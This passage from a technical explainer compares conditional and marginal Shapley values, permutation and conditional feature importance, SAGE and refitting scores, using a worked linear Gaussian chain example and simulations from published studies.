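| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| all three | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The Shapley formula for three players then gives

- φ₁ = (1/3)(1 − 0) + (1/6)(2 − 2) + (1/6)(2.5 − 2.5) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2.5) = 1/3
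- φ₂ = (1/3)(2 − 0) + (1/6)(2 − 1) + (1/6)(2.5 − 2.5) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2.5) = 5/6
- φ₃ = (1/3)(2.5 − 0) + (1/6)(2.5 − 1) + (1/6)(2.5 − 2) + (1/3)(2.5 − 2) = 4/3

These add up to 2.5, as do the marginal values of 0, 1 and 1.5. All of X₁'s credit comes from the two orders in which it is added first, when learning that x₁ = 1 raises the best guess from 0 to 1. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₃. Once X₃ is known, X₁ could still improve the guess for X₂, but for this individual the guess is 2 with or without X₁.

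If we replace f with the best predictor of Y, which is x₃ alone, the marginal values become 0, 0 and 3, and the conditional values become 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. For this individual, X₂ therefore gets a conditional value of 5/6 whether the model gives it half of the weight or none. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) get the same three conditional numbers for the same chain by crediting each feature for how much it reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y. They object that X₁ and X₂ get credit although both are redundant once X₃ is known. This happens because a Shapley value averages over all orders, including those in which X₃ is added last. They propose taking the smallest contribution instead of the average, which leaves only X₃ with a positive score.

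### A matrix form for linear models

Chen and colleagues found an efficient way to do this calculation for any linear model with normally distributed features. Let β be the row of coefficients and μ the vector of means. For a coalition S, let Q_S be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each known feature and a 0 for each unknown one. Let U_S contain the coefficients Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ from the conditioning formula, where A is the unknown group and B the known one, with zeros everywhere else. Q_S keeps the known values and U_S fills in the unknown ones:

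E[X | X_S = x_S] = μ + (Q_S + U_S)(x − μ)

Because f is linear, its expected value is f evaluated at this vector. Taking the Shapley average of what feature i adds gives

φᵢ = β Tᵢ (x − μ), where Tᵢ = Σ w_S [(Q_{S∪{i}} + U_{S∪{i}}) − (Q_S + U_S)]

The sum runs over the coalitions without i, and w_S is the Shapley weight. The number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, but Tᵢ does not depend on x, so one can compute it once and then explain any number of predictions with a few matrix multiplications. If the features are independent, every U_S is zero and the formula reduces to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the marginal value.

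For the chain example, the result is

- φ₁ = (3/8)x₁ − (1/72)x₃
- φ₂ = −(1/4)x₁ + (3/4)x₂ − (5/36)x₃
- φ₃ = −(1/8)x₁ − (1/4)x₂ + (47/72)x₃

If we add the three lines, the x₁ terms cancel and 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ remains. A higher x₁ does not change the prediction, so the 3/8 that X₁ gains per unit has to come from the other two features, which lose 1/4 and 1/8.

### Body mass index and the list of features

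Chen and colleagues applied this method to their mortality model, which they had trained without BMI on data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). They first calculated conditional values for only the model's four features, which were similar to the marginal values but shifted slightly because of correlation. BMI received credit only when they added it to the list of features to explain, without changing the model, and the other features then received relatively less.

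The same thing happens in the chain. If we explain f with only X₂ and X₃ on the list, their conditional values for the individual (1, 2, 3) are 1 and 1.5, which happen to equal the marginal values for this individual. Adding X₁ to the list lowers each of these values by 1/6 and gives X₁ a value of 1/3.

Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias. A lender's model might leave out race but still track it through an applicant's neighborhood, and a conditional explanation can include race anyway. They acknowledge that other methods, such as a simple correlation analysis, can also find these proxies.

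Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, regard the dependence on the list as a defect. They point out that adding C, an exact copy of a feature B, to the list changes no predictions and provides no new information, but changes the credit of every feature that overlaps or interacts with B. In the chain, if we list X₂, X₃ and a copy of X₃, the credit of X₂ falls from 1 to 2/3. X₃ and its copy get 11/12 each, for a total of 11/6, up from 1.5. Two fairness auditors of the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature if only one of them listed a redundant column.

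Treating closely related features as a single player restores the original split in this example, but someone has to decide which features belong together. One can also argue that the scores should depend on the list of features, because a conditional Shapley value measures what a feature adds to what the other listed features already reveal. I think this is right, but it makes a conditional score hard to interpret without the list. Marginal values depend less on the list, because adding a column that the model ignores never changes them.

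An apparent failure of additivity has the same origin. Sundararajan and Najmi take their function y² from the previous section and add a second function, x. At the point they examine, y gets a credit of 22.5 for the first function if it is the only feature listed, and none for the second, which does not involve y. But y gets only 13.25 for the sum x + y², with both features listed. The discrepancy disappears if we list both features throughout, because y then gets 11.25 for the first function and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25. The same problem can arise when someone explains the trees of a random forest separately and lists only the features that each tree uses.

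### A simulation with a correlation of 0.8

NHANES has no exact answer to compare the scores with. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated a case that does. It has five normally distributed features with variance 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.8, the others are independent, and the model is f = 2·x₁ + x₃. The scores here are global, so they split the variance of the model's predictions across the whole population among the features instead of explaining one prediction.

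The exact scores for X₁ and X₂ follow from the variance of the term 2·x₁, which is 4. Knowing X₁ accounts for all of it, while knowing only X₂ accounts for 0.8² · 4 = 2.56. X₂ comes before X₁ in half of the orders, where it contributes 2.56, and it contributes nothing in the other half. Its conditional score is therefore the average, 1.28, and X₁ gets the remaining 2.72. The marginal scores are 0 for X₂ and 4 for X₁. Both methods give X₃ a score of 1.

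Gnasso drew 60 samples of 500 people each and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the scores. The conditional interval for X₂ excluded zero in all 60 samples, while the marginal interval excluded it in only 5%, about as often as expected by chance. The conditional intervals for X₁ and X₂ were too narrow, containing the true scores in only 77% and 70% of samples, respectively. A larger sample would not bring the two methods closer together, because they measure different quantities, with true values for X₂ of 1.28 (conditional) and 0 (marginal).

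Gnasso describes the conditional score both as a measure of which features carry information about the prediction and as a statement of "model-internal feature use". The second description does not fit X₂, because the model does not use it.

### Three meanings of "true to the data"

"True to the data" can mean that an explanation evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. Conditional Shapley values do this by definition, as long as the conditional distributions are correct.

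Being true to the data can also mean that the scores reflect associations in the data. Conditional Shapley values do this too, with two qualifications. First, a positive score does not show which kind of association a feature has. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish a feature that is independent of the target from one that adds nothing once all the others are known. X₁ has a correlation of 0.5 with Y, so it is not independent of Y, but it adds nothing once X₂ and X₃ are known. A Shapley value averages over these two situations and everything in between. Second, the association is with the model's prediction, and it carries over to the target only to the extent that the model is accurate.

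"True to the data" can also mean that the scores reflect the mechanism that produced the data. Chen and colleagues define the phrase in terms of correlations, but they recommend conditional values to researchers who care more about "a natural mechanism in the world" than about a particular model. Conditional values cannot always reflect that mechanism. The chain and the reversed chain have the same covariances, so X₁ gets 1/3 in both, although raising X₁ in the world affects the prediction only in the original chain. Any score that depends only on the model and the joint distribution of the features will be the same for both chains, so it cannot measure the effect of an intervention correctly in both. A high conditional score can still be a reason to study a feature further, as in the gene-expression study by Chen and colleagues.

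### Further objections

Even the sign of a conditional Shapley value can be misleading. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, f = 100x + y, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The average output is about 67. If y = 0, then x must be 1 and the output is 100. If y = 1, the output is either 101 or 1, with an average of 51. For people with x = 1, the conditional Shapley value of y is therefore about +16 if y = 0 and −8 if y = 1, even though raising y always raises the output. The scores reasonably describe what y reveals, but anyone who used them to decide how to change y would move it in the wrong direction.

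Sundararajan and Najmi also show that conditioning directly on the rows of a data set can give all features equal scores, whatever the model is. If every value in a person's row is unique, any single feature identifies the row. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so the scores end up equal. This objection applies to one way of estimating the conditional distribution and does not affect the chain example, where the distribution is known. But it shows that conditional values for continuous features require some assumption about how people with similar feature values resemble each other.

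Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. Conditioning requires a model of how the features are related, with up to 2^d distributions to estimate for d features, while the marginal expectation requires predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful in the right context. This answers the complaint that there are two value functions, since it is sensible to ask both what the model uses and what a feature reveals. But it does not make either value easier to compute reliably or change the dependence on the list of features.

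## Errors from extrapolation and from estimating conditional distributions

In the chain example, we know both the model and the distribution of the features, so every marginal and conditional value is exact. An analyst usually has only a finite sample from the distribution. Extrapolation and the estimation of conditional distributions, the two sides of the catch-22 that Kumar and colleagues describe, then become sources of error. Either error can be large enough to reverse a feature ranking.

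### Queries in empty regions

Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much the model's loss rises when we shuffle a feature's column in the data. Shuffling gives each row an independent draw from the feature's own distribution, so PFI evaluates the model on the same kind of mismatched inputs as the marginal expectation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later extended with Zhou) explains why this can exaggerate the importance of correlated features.

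Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.9, and the target is x₁ plus a little noise. The data then lie close to the diagonal. If shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9 in a row where both features were about 0.1, the model has to predict at (0.1, 0.9), where there is no training data nearby and the right answer is still 0.1.

A decision tree splits the input space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average target of the training rows in each leaf. A leaf that covers the empty corner has to extend to the diagonal to contain any rows. If it extends down to rows near (0.1, 0.1), the tree predicts about 0.1; if it extends sideways to rows near (0.9, 0.9), the tree predicts about 0.9. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction falls in between. This raises the loss and makes x₂ look important, although x₂ has no effect on the target.

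Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on data of this kind, with 200 points each. Near the data, the average prediction depended almost only on x₁, as it should, but in the empty corners it depended on both features. They also trained 100 neural networks, whose predictions were similar near the diagonal but varied widely away from it. Squared loss penalizes deviations in either direction, so these random fluctuations also raise the apparent importance of a feature.

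### A test with known coefficients

Their main simulation has ten features and a known linear truth:

Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent, except that a Gaussian copula links x₁ and x₂. This means drawing two correlated normal variables and converting each to a uniform one according to its quantile. Hooker and Mentch set the correlation parameter to either 0 or 0.9 and drew 50 data sets of 2,000 rows for each value. On each data set, they trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear regression, and ranked the features by PFI.

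With a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients, including the tie among x₁ to x₅. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, which has a larger coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

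Mismatched inputs only partly explain why the importance of both features rises when both affect the target equally. Hooker and Mentch add that features that move together carry a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

In a second simulation, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8 and the sample size ranged from 100 to 5,000. As the sample grew, the inflation disappeared if the correlation was weak, but if the correlation was strong, some remained even at 5,000 rows.

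The same thing seems to happen with real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under PFI but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, which avoids extrapolation. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness because they also average predictions for mismatched rows.

These scores misdescribe how Y depends on the features. They may not be wrong about the forest, because its output at (0.1, 0.9) does change with x₂. PFI correctly detects this dependence, although much of it lies where there are no data. The objection to these scores is strongest when scientists use the model only as a stand-in for the process that generated the data, as many do.

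### Why linear examples are informative

The linear regressions kept the correct order for a reason that Hooker and Mentch state as a theorem. If least squares gives feature j the coefficient β̂ⱼ, the expected PFI under squared loss, summed over the rows, is

2·β̂ⱼ²·Σᵢ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average. To see why, suppose that shuffling replaces xᵢⱼ with x′. The prediction changes by β̂ⱼ(x′ − xᵢⱼ). The squared error grows by the square of this change, plus a term that multiplies the change by the row's original error. That second term averages to zero, because least-squares errors sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. The mean square of the difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, which gives the formula.

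No other feature appears in it. In the simulation, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1/12, so its PFI per row is 1/6 whatever its correlation with x₂. If the truth is linear, a linear model is as reliable in an empty corner as in the middle of the data, apart from errors in the estimated coefficients. (Those errors do grow when features are strongly correlated, but the small noise in this simulation kept them small.)

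Linear Gaussian examples are useful for comparing definitions because they can rule out extrapolation errors. In the chain, f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ is correct by definition for every input. For the individual (1, 2, 3), X₁ has a marginal Shapley value of 0 and a conditional one of 1/3, and extrapolation cannot explain any of that difference. The chain cannot illustrate the separate problem of a model behaving badly outside the data.

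Extrapolation is also a matter of degree when features are Gaussian. A joint normal distribution gives every combination of values a positive density unless one feature is an exact linear function of the others. In the chain, the gap between X₃ and X₂ is the noise term U₃, which is larger than 3 in either direction for about 0.3% of individuals. If we draw X₂ and X₃ independently, the gap has a variance of 2 + 3 = 5 and is larger than 3 in either direction about 18% of the time. A training set of 1,000 rows would therefore contain about three such cases, while 1,000 rows with the two features drawn independently would contain about 180. A flexible model would have a little data to learn from in this region, and more if the sample grew. In the binary example where x₁ always equals x₂, by contrast, no sample will ever contain (0, 1).

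Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, estimated how often a marginal Shapley calculation feeds a model unrealistic inputs. They trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones and applied it to the rows used in the calculation. The classifier flagged 54% of these rows as unrealistic for a bike-rental data set and 45% for census data. When they drew each missing feature separately instead of jointly, the rates rose to 76% and 69%. The percentages depend on the cutoff they chose for the classifier's score. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people can deliberately shape a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to make its explanations misleading.

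### Restricting the shuffle

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three ways to keep the queries close to the data. The first, GCMR, works as follows:

1. Convert each feature to a standard normal scale by matching quantiles.
2. Predict the converted feature of interest from the others, and record the prediction errors, or residuals.
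3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The conversions keep the new values within the observed range. When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled residuals without the conversions, using two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range. They prove that, with the conversions, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features.

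The second method, GKnock, uses the same conversions but replaces the feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that can be swapped with the original without changing the joint distribution. The third measures how much the prediction changes when a feature moves across a narrow interval around its real value, as in accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, and turns these small changes into two importance indices.

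They then repeated the ten-feature simulation. With ordinary shuffling and a correlation of 0.9, the forests again exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂. This time the neural networks did not, and their scores stayed close to 1/6, the value without correlation. These networks predicted new data almost perfectly, so a model that has learned the true function well may also extrapolate well. With GCMR and GKnock, the scores of the linear models and neural networks nearly matched the theoretical values, while those of the forests varied more.

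However, Hooker and Mentch did not use these theoretical values. GCMR and GKnock estimate conditional feature importance (CFI), the rise in loss when each value of a feature is replaced with a draw from its distribution given all the other features. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct CFI of x₁ is only 0.033, compared with a PFI of 0.167 for the true function. This is lower than the CFI of x₇, which is 0.044 although its coefficient is half as large. The restricted shuffle avoids extrapolation by measuring a different quantity, and for someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to x₁, the new ranking is at least as misleading as the old one.

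One of the two ALE indices was far from the theoretical values in both size and ranking, and Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that extrapolation still affects it. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which matches the coefficients but not the CFI values.

The most extreme example uses the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 features. A linear regression that also included products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in house prices on test data. Under ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots was by far the most important feature, with a PFI of about 220, even though the variance of the prices is only about 84. GCMR reduced the score to 0.72, while GKnock reduced it only to 54. Some of this decline would occur even without extrapolation, because CFI is lower than PFI for correlated features. But the two methods are meant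 to estimate the same quantity, and their estimates differ by a factor of 75, so at least one of them must be very inaccurate.

SHAP produced equally strange results for this regression. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. The calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000 for the same house.

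A random forest trained on the same data was hardly affected. This reverses the ranking from the ten-feature simulation, where the forests did worst and the linear models did best. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it cannot predict anything outside their range. A product of two features has no such limit and can become very large when the two values rarely occur together. Linear models therefore extrapolate safely only if they have no interactions and the true relationship is also linear without interactions.

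### Ways to estimate a conditional distribution

Computing a marginal expectation does not require a model of the features, because one can copy the missing values from randomly chosen rows, but the result still has sampling error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant, with 100 background rows per run. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. Using more background rows reduces sampling error but requires more computation.

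Estimates of conditional expectations can be wrong even with many draws, because the distribution sampled from may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues divide this error into observation bias, which comes from having too little data, and structural bias, which comes from assumptions that do not hold. Strong assumptions reduce observation bias but can introduce structural bias.

The simplest approach is to assume that the features are jointly normal, estimate their means and covariances, and apply the conditioning formula from the first section. According to *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, this is fast but works only for numeric features. A Gaussian copula lets each feature have any distribution but still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, write that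 both methods perform poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

Shuffling residuals avoids specifying the noise distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this works in large samples if each feature is a function of the others plus independent noise and one can estimate that function accurately. Jointly normal features meet the first condition, but *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls that condition restrictive in general.

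Nearest-neighbor methods instead give more weight to rows that resemble the one being explained. If the matching is too strict, the estimates depend on too few rows, a problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with conditioning directly on the rows of a data set. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model is f = 10·x₂, and x₁ is independent of x₂. Only one of 100 rows has x₁ = 5, and its prediction is 10. The estimated expectation given x₁ = 5 is therefore also 10, and x₁ gets a Shapley value of about 5 instead of 0. Looser matching reduces this problem, but if every row counts equally, the method no longer conditions on anything.

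Adversarial random forests can also handle categorical features. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compute CFI. The method first shuffles each column separately to create artificial data, and trains a forest to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. It then generates better artificial rows from the forest's leaves and trains a new forest, repeating this until the forest does no better than chance. The features should then be roughly independent within each leaf. To draw one feature given the others, the method picks a leaf that fits the known values and draws from the feature's distribution in that leaf.

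In a simulation with two numeric features and two ten-level categorical features, this method detected the relevant features about as well as the best knockoff method. Knockoffs that treated the categories as Gaussian variables detected the relevant categorical feature only in very large samples. Averaging over 20 draws per row instead of one improved the results, and generating those draws was much faster than generating 20 sets of knockoffs.

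### Regression and tabular foundation models

Training a second model to predict f(x) from the known features removes the need to sample or to evaluate f on artificial rows. But it usually requires a separate regression for each coalition, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, to reduce the computation. TabPFN takes a table of examples and predicts outcomes for new rows without further training. The paper compares methods by the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated value of each coalition. This average is smallest when the estimate is the true conditional expectation, though it is usually not zero even then. The following table gives the results for three data sets, whose features have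 an average absolute correlation of 0.89 (abalone), 0.35 (diabetes) and 0.20 (wine).

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Time for abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features assumed independent | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 1 min |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | 4 min |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 15 min |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 2 h 34 min |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 1 h 9 min |
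| TabPFN (version 2, eight estimators) | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 2 min |

TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods on CPUs, so the running times are not directly comparable. The first row is the marginal expectation, which the criterion disadvantages by design. Its score on the abalone data shows how much the marginal and conditional expectations differ when features are strongly correlated.

No method was the most accurate in every test. TabPFN was the most accurate for abalone and diabetes. For wine, its error was twice that of separate random forests and about the same as when assuming independence, although the paper describes it as only slightly worse. The wine model is a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and the paper recommends explaining such models with tree-based regressions. In simulations with eight normally distributed features, the methods that assumed a Gaussian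 or similar form were the most accurate, but they became notably worse when the data came from a different distribution.

Regression estimates are also less reliable where data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature that was close to 0 in 99.9% of rows and close to 10 in the rest. They trained a single neural network to estimate the conditional expectations for all coalitions. The attributions computed from its estimates were large for the noise feature in the rare rows, even when the network was trained on the full data.

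### How a poor sampler brings extrapolation back

Suppose we explain f in the chain for someone with X₃ = 3, but underestimate the dependence between X₂ and X₃. The correct conditional mean of X₂ is (2/3)x₃ = 2. A sampler that uses half the correct slope draws values with a mean of 1, so the expected prediction becomes 2, halfway between the marginal value of 1.5 and the conditional value of 2.5. If the sampler keeps the overall variance of X₂ at 2, its draws have a variance of 5/3 instead of 2/3. About 22% of the draws are then negative, compared with 0.7% for real individuals with X₃ = 3 and 50% for marginal draws. If f is linear, the only error is in the average prediction. A random forest would also have to predict for these unrealistic inputs, so its extrapolation errors would return.

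In adversarial random forests, the minimum number of rows per leaf controls how closely the new values depend on the other features. With one leaf for the whole data set, the method would draw every feature independently of the others, and CFI would become PFI. With very small leaves, the new values barely differ from the old ones, and real effects become hard to detect. Blesch and colleagues present the setting as a way to move between marginal and conditional importance. Two analysts who use different settings are therefore measuring different things.

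A sampler can be right on average and still be wrong for almost everyone. Suppose a feature has a residual variance of 0.5 in one half of the population and 1.5 in the other, and the model's coefficient for it is 1. With correct conditional draws, the mean squared change in the prediction is twice the residual variance, so it is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. Shuffling the residuals across the whole population gives every new value a residual variance of 1, which changes these scores to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Both methods average 2, but shuffling makes the score too high in the first group and too low in the second. The shuffled draws are also unrealistically spread out in the first group.

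In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) warn about errors of this kind in scores for individual predictions. They estimate the feature's whole conditional distribution with Bayesian regression trees, the most consistently accurate of the seven methods they compared in simulations. They also prove that, if the loss is bounded, the error in the scores shrinks at least as fast as the error in the estimated distribution.

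CFI has some protection against a bad sampler. If a feature adds nothing about the target once the others are known, its CFI should be zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches zero if either the model ignores the feature or the sampler is accurate, a property they call double robustness. In the chain, X₁ gets a CFI of zero with any sampler because f does not use it. X₂ is also redundant for predicting Y, but f uses it, so its CFI is zero only with an accurate sampler. Conditional Shapley values lack protection from bad estimates even for X₁, because X₁'s credit comes entirely from estimates of X₂ and X₃ given X₁.

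### Confidence intervals for conditional scores

Blesch and colleagues test whether a feature's CFI is above zero with a t-test on the per-row changes in loss. In 10,000 simulations with ten correlated normal features and 1,000 rows, the test wrongly flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time, as intended, when leaves had at least 20 rows. The rate was slightly higher with large leaves and lower with small ones. The test assumes the sampler is correct, so it does not account for errors in the estimated distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the usual estimate of a score's variance fails when the true score is zero, which is the case a test has to handle, and they propose a correction.

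Such methods are very recent for conditional Shapley scores. Gnasso reports that the developers of *xplainfi* chose not to offer confidence intervals because nobody had established how often they would contain the true score. Gnasso's own method estimates the dependence between features on one part of the data and computes the scores on another. It also removes a bias that arises because the scores depend on the squared difference between f(x) and its conditional expectation. Estimating the expectation by averaging B draws and then squaring the difference gives a result that is too high, on average, by the conditional variance divided by B. Gnasso splits the draws into two batches, computes the difference from each, and multiplies the two differences, which gives the correct value on average.

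In simulations with 500 rows, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of samples when the features were independent. They became less reliable as the correlation between X₁ and X₂ rose. At a correlation of 0.6, they contained the true score of X₁ in 93% of samples but that of X₂ in only 78%. At 0.9, the figures were 73% for X₁ and 68% for X₂. Larger samples do not solve this, because the estimated standard errors remain too small. Gnasso recommends reporting a joint score for features with a correlation of about 0.9 or more, or estimating the variance by resampling the data.

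These simulations assumed the correct form of dependence. In another simulation, X₁ and X₂ followed each other closely at low values and more loosely at high ones, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent. The method then underestimated the importance of X₁ and overestimated that of X₂, and the intervals contained the true scores in 80% and 88% of samples, respectively. Gnasso derives an upper limit on this bias that depends on how far the assumed dependence is from the true one. A larger sample would make the intervals narrower but leave them centered on the wrong value.

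## Several importance measures on one causal graph

Importance measures can disagree about a model even without estimation error. Molnar and colleagues show this with the altered linear model that inspired the chain example. X₂ and X₃, the two features the model uses, are relevant under PFI, but only X₃ is relevant under CFI. All three features are relevant under the conditional SAGE value function.

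The chain example produces the same pattern, and we can derive every score in it exactly. All these scores are global and use a loss, here squared error, to compare the predictions of f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ with the target Y. The earlier Shapley values for the chain used only the predictions.

### Replacing one feature

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) writes PFI and CFI as one formula, the increase in expected loss after replacing feature j with new values X̃ⱼ. PFI draws X̃ⱼ independently of the other features and Y, while CFI draws it conditional on all the other features but not on Y.

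For a linear model with coefficients βⱼ, the replacement changes the error Y − f by βⱼ(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ). The rise in mean squared error is therefore

2βⱼ E[(Y − f)(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)] + βⱼ² E[(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)²]

Under PFI, the first expectation equals Cov(Y − f, Xⱼ) and the second equals 2·Var(Xⱼ). Because f itself contains the term βⱼXⱼ, the first part includes −2βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), which cancels the second part. What remains is

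PFIⱼ = 2βⱼ [Cov(Y, Xⱼ) − Σ βₖ Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the other features k. The bracket measures how strongly feature j varies with the part of the target that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. With the covariances of the chain, we get

- PFI₁ = 0, because β₁ = 0
- PFI₂ = 2·0.5·(2 − 0.5·2) = 1
- PFI₃ = 2·0.5·(3 − 0.5·2) = 2

Hooker and Mentch's formula for least-squares models, twice the squared coefficient times the variance, would give X₃ an importance of only 1.5. The formula does not apply here because f is not a least-squares fit. Because f gives X₃ too little weight, its errors still correlate with X₃, and shuffling X₃ increases the loss by 0.5 more than the formula gives.

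For CFI, the same calculation holds with every covariance taken given the other features. Those features are then fixed and cannot covary with Xⱼ, so the sum disappears:

CFIⱼ = 2βⱼ E[Cov(Y, Xⱼ | all other features)]

X₁ gets zero again because its coefficient is zero. X₂ gets zero because Y = X₃ + U_Y, so once we know X₃, only U_Y still varies, and U_Y is independent of X₂. Given X₁ and X₂, X₃ varies only through its noise term, which has variance 1 and enters Y with coefficient 1, so CFI₃ = 2·0.5·1 = 1.

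X₂ scores zero even though replacing its value changes the predictions. Given X₁ and X₃, X₂ still has a variance of 1/2, so a new draw changes the prediction by 0.25·2·(1/2) = 0.25 in mean square. Some predictions get better and others get worse, but the average error stays the same because the real value of X₂ was no more useful for predicting Y than the random replacement.

### SAGE: scoring a feature across all subsets

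PFI and CFI remove one feature at a time while the model keeps all the others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that if two features are perfectly correlated, retraining the model without one of them does not worsen its predictions, so both look unimportant however much they contribute together. CFI has the same weakness. Their alternative, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), measures what a feature adds to every subset of the others.

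SAGE starts with the expected prediction f_S when only the features in S are known, which is the same quantity that SHAP uses. It then asks how much more accurate this prediction is than the average prediction f_∅:

v(S) = E[(Y − f_∅)²] − E[(Y − f_S(X_S))²]

This reduction in error is the SAGE value function. The SAGE values are its Shapley values, so they divide the model's total gain in accuracy among the features. As with SHAP, f_S can be the marginal or the conditional expectation. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional expectation, but their algorithm draws the missing features from the marginal distribution to save computation. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each feature.

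In the chain, the average prediction is 0 and its squared error is the variance of Y, which is 4. If only X₃ is known, the conditional expectation of the model's output is (5/6)x₃, as before. The error is then

Y − (5/6)X₃ = (1/6)X₃ + U_Y

with a mean square of 3/36 + 1 = 13/12. The conditional value of X₃ alone is therefore 4 − 13/12 = 35/12, or about 2.92. The same steps give 1 for X₁ and 2 for X₂. With the marginal expectation, the predictions from one feature are 0, 0.5·x₂ and 0.5·x₃, and the values are 0, 1.5 and 2.25.

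This 2.92 is more than the value of all three features together, which is 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. The predictions improve when X₂ is unknown because f gives half of its weight to X₂, which should get none. The conditional expectation replaces X₂ with (2/3)x₃, which shifts most of that weight back to X₃.

### Refitting the model

Another way to measure a feature's importance is to train a new model without it and see how much worse that model performs. Ewald and colleagues call this score by its established name, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Refitting needs no artificial rows, so it avoids both extrapolation and conditional sampling. But the new model can use the remaining features differently, so the score measures how replaceable the feature is for the training method rather than how f uses it.

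With unlimited data, a refitted model in the chain would be the best predictor of Y from the features it has. Its error is 1 with all three features, and stays 1 if either X₁ or X₂ is left out. Without X₃, the best predictor is x₂ and the error is 2. The refitting scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are therefore 0, 0 and 1.

These numbers come from comparing refitted models with a refitted full model. The formula in Ewald and colleagues' guide instead subtracts the error of the model under study. For f, whose error is 1.25, that would give −0.25 for X₁, −0.25 for X₂ and 0.75 for X₃. Two scores are negative because retraining removes the deliberate fault in f, whichever feature is left out. Both baselines give the same scores if the model is already the best predictor.

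### The scores side by side

The table below shows the results. "Alone" means the SAGE value function for a single feature, while the SAGE values average over all subsets.

| Measure | X₁ (unused) | X₂ (used, adds nothing about Y given X₃) | X₃ (used, informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal SAGE, alone | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Marginal SAGE value | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| CFI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
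| Refitting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SAGE, alone | 1 | 2 | 2.92 |
| Conditional SAGE value | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.66 |

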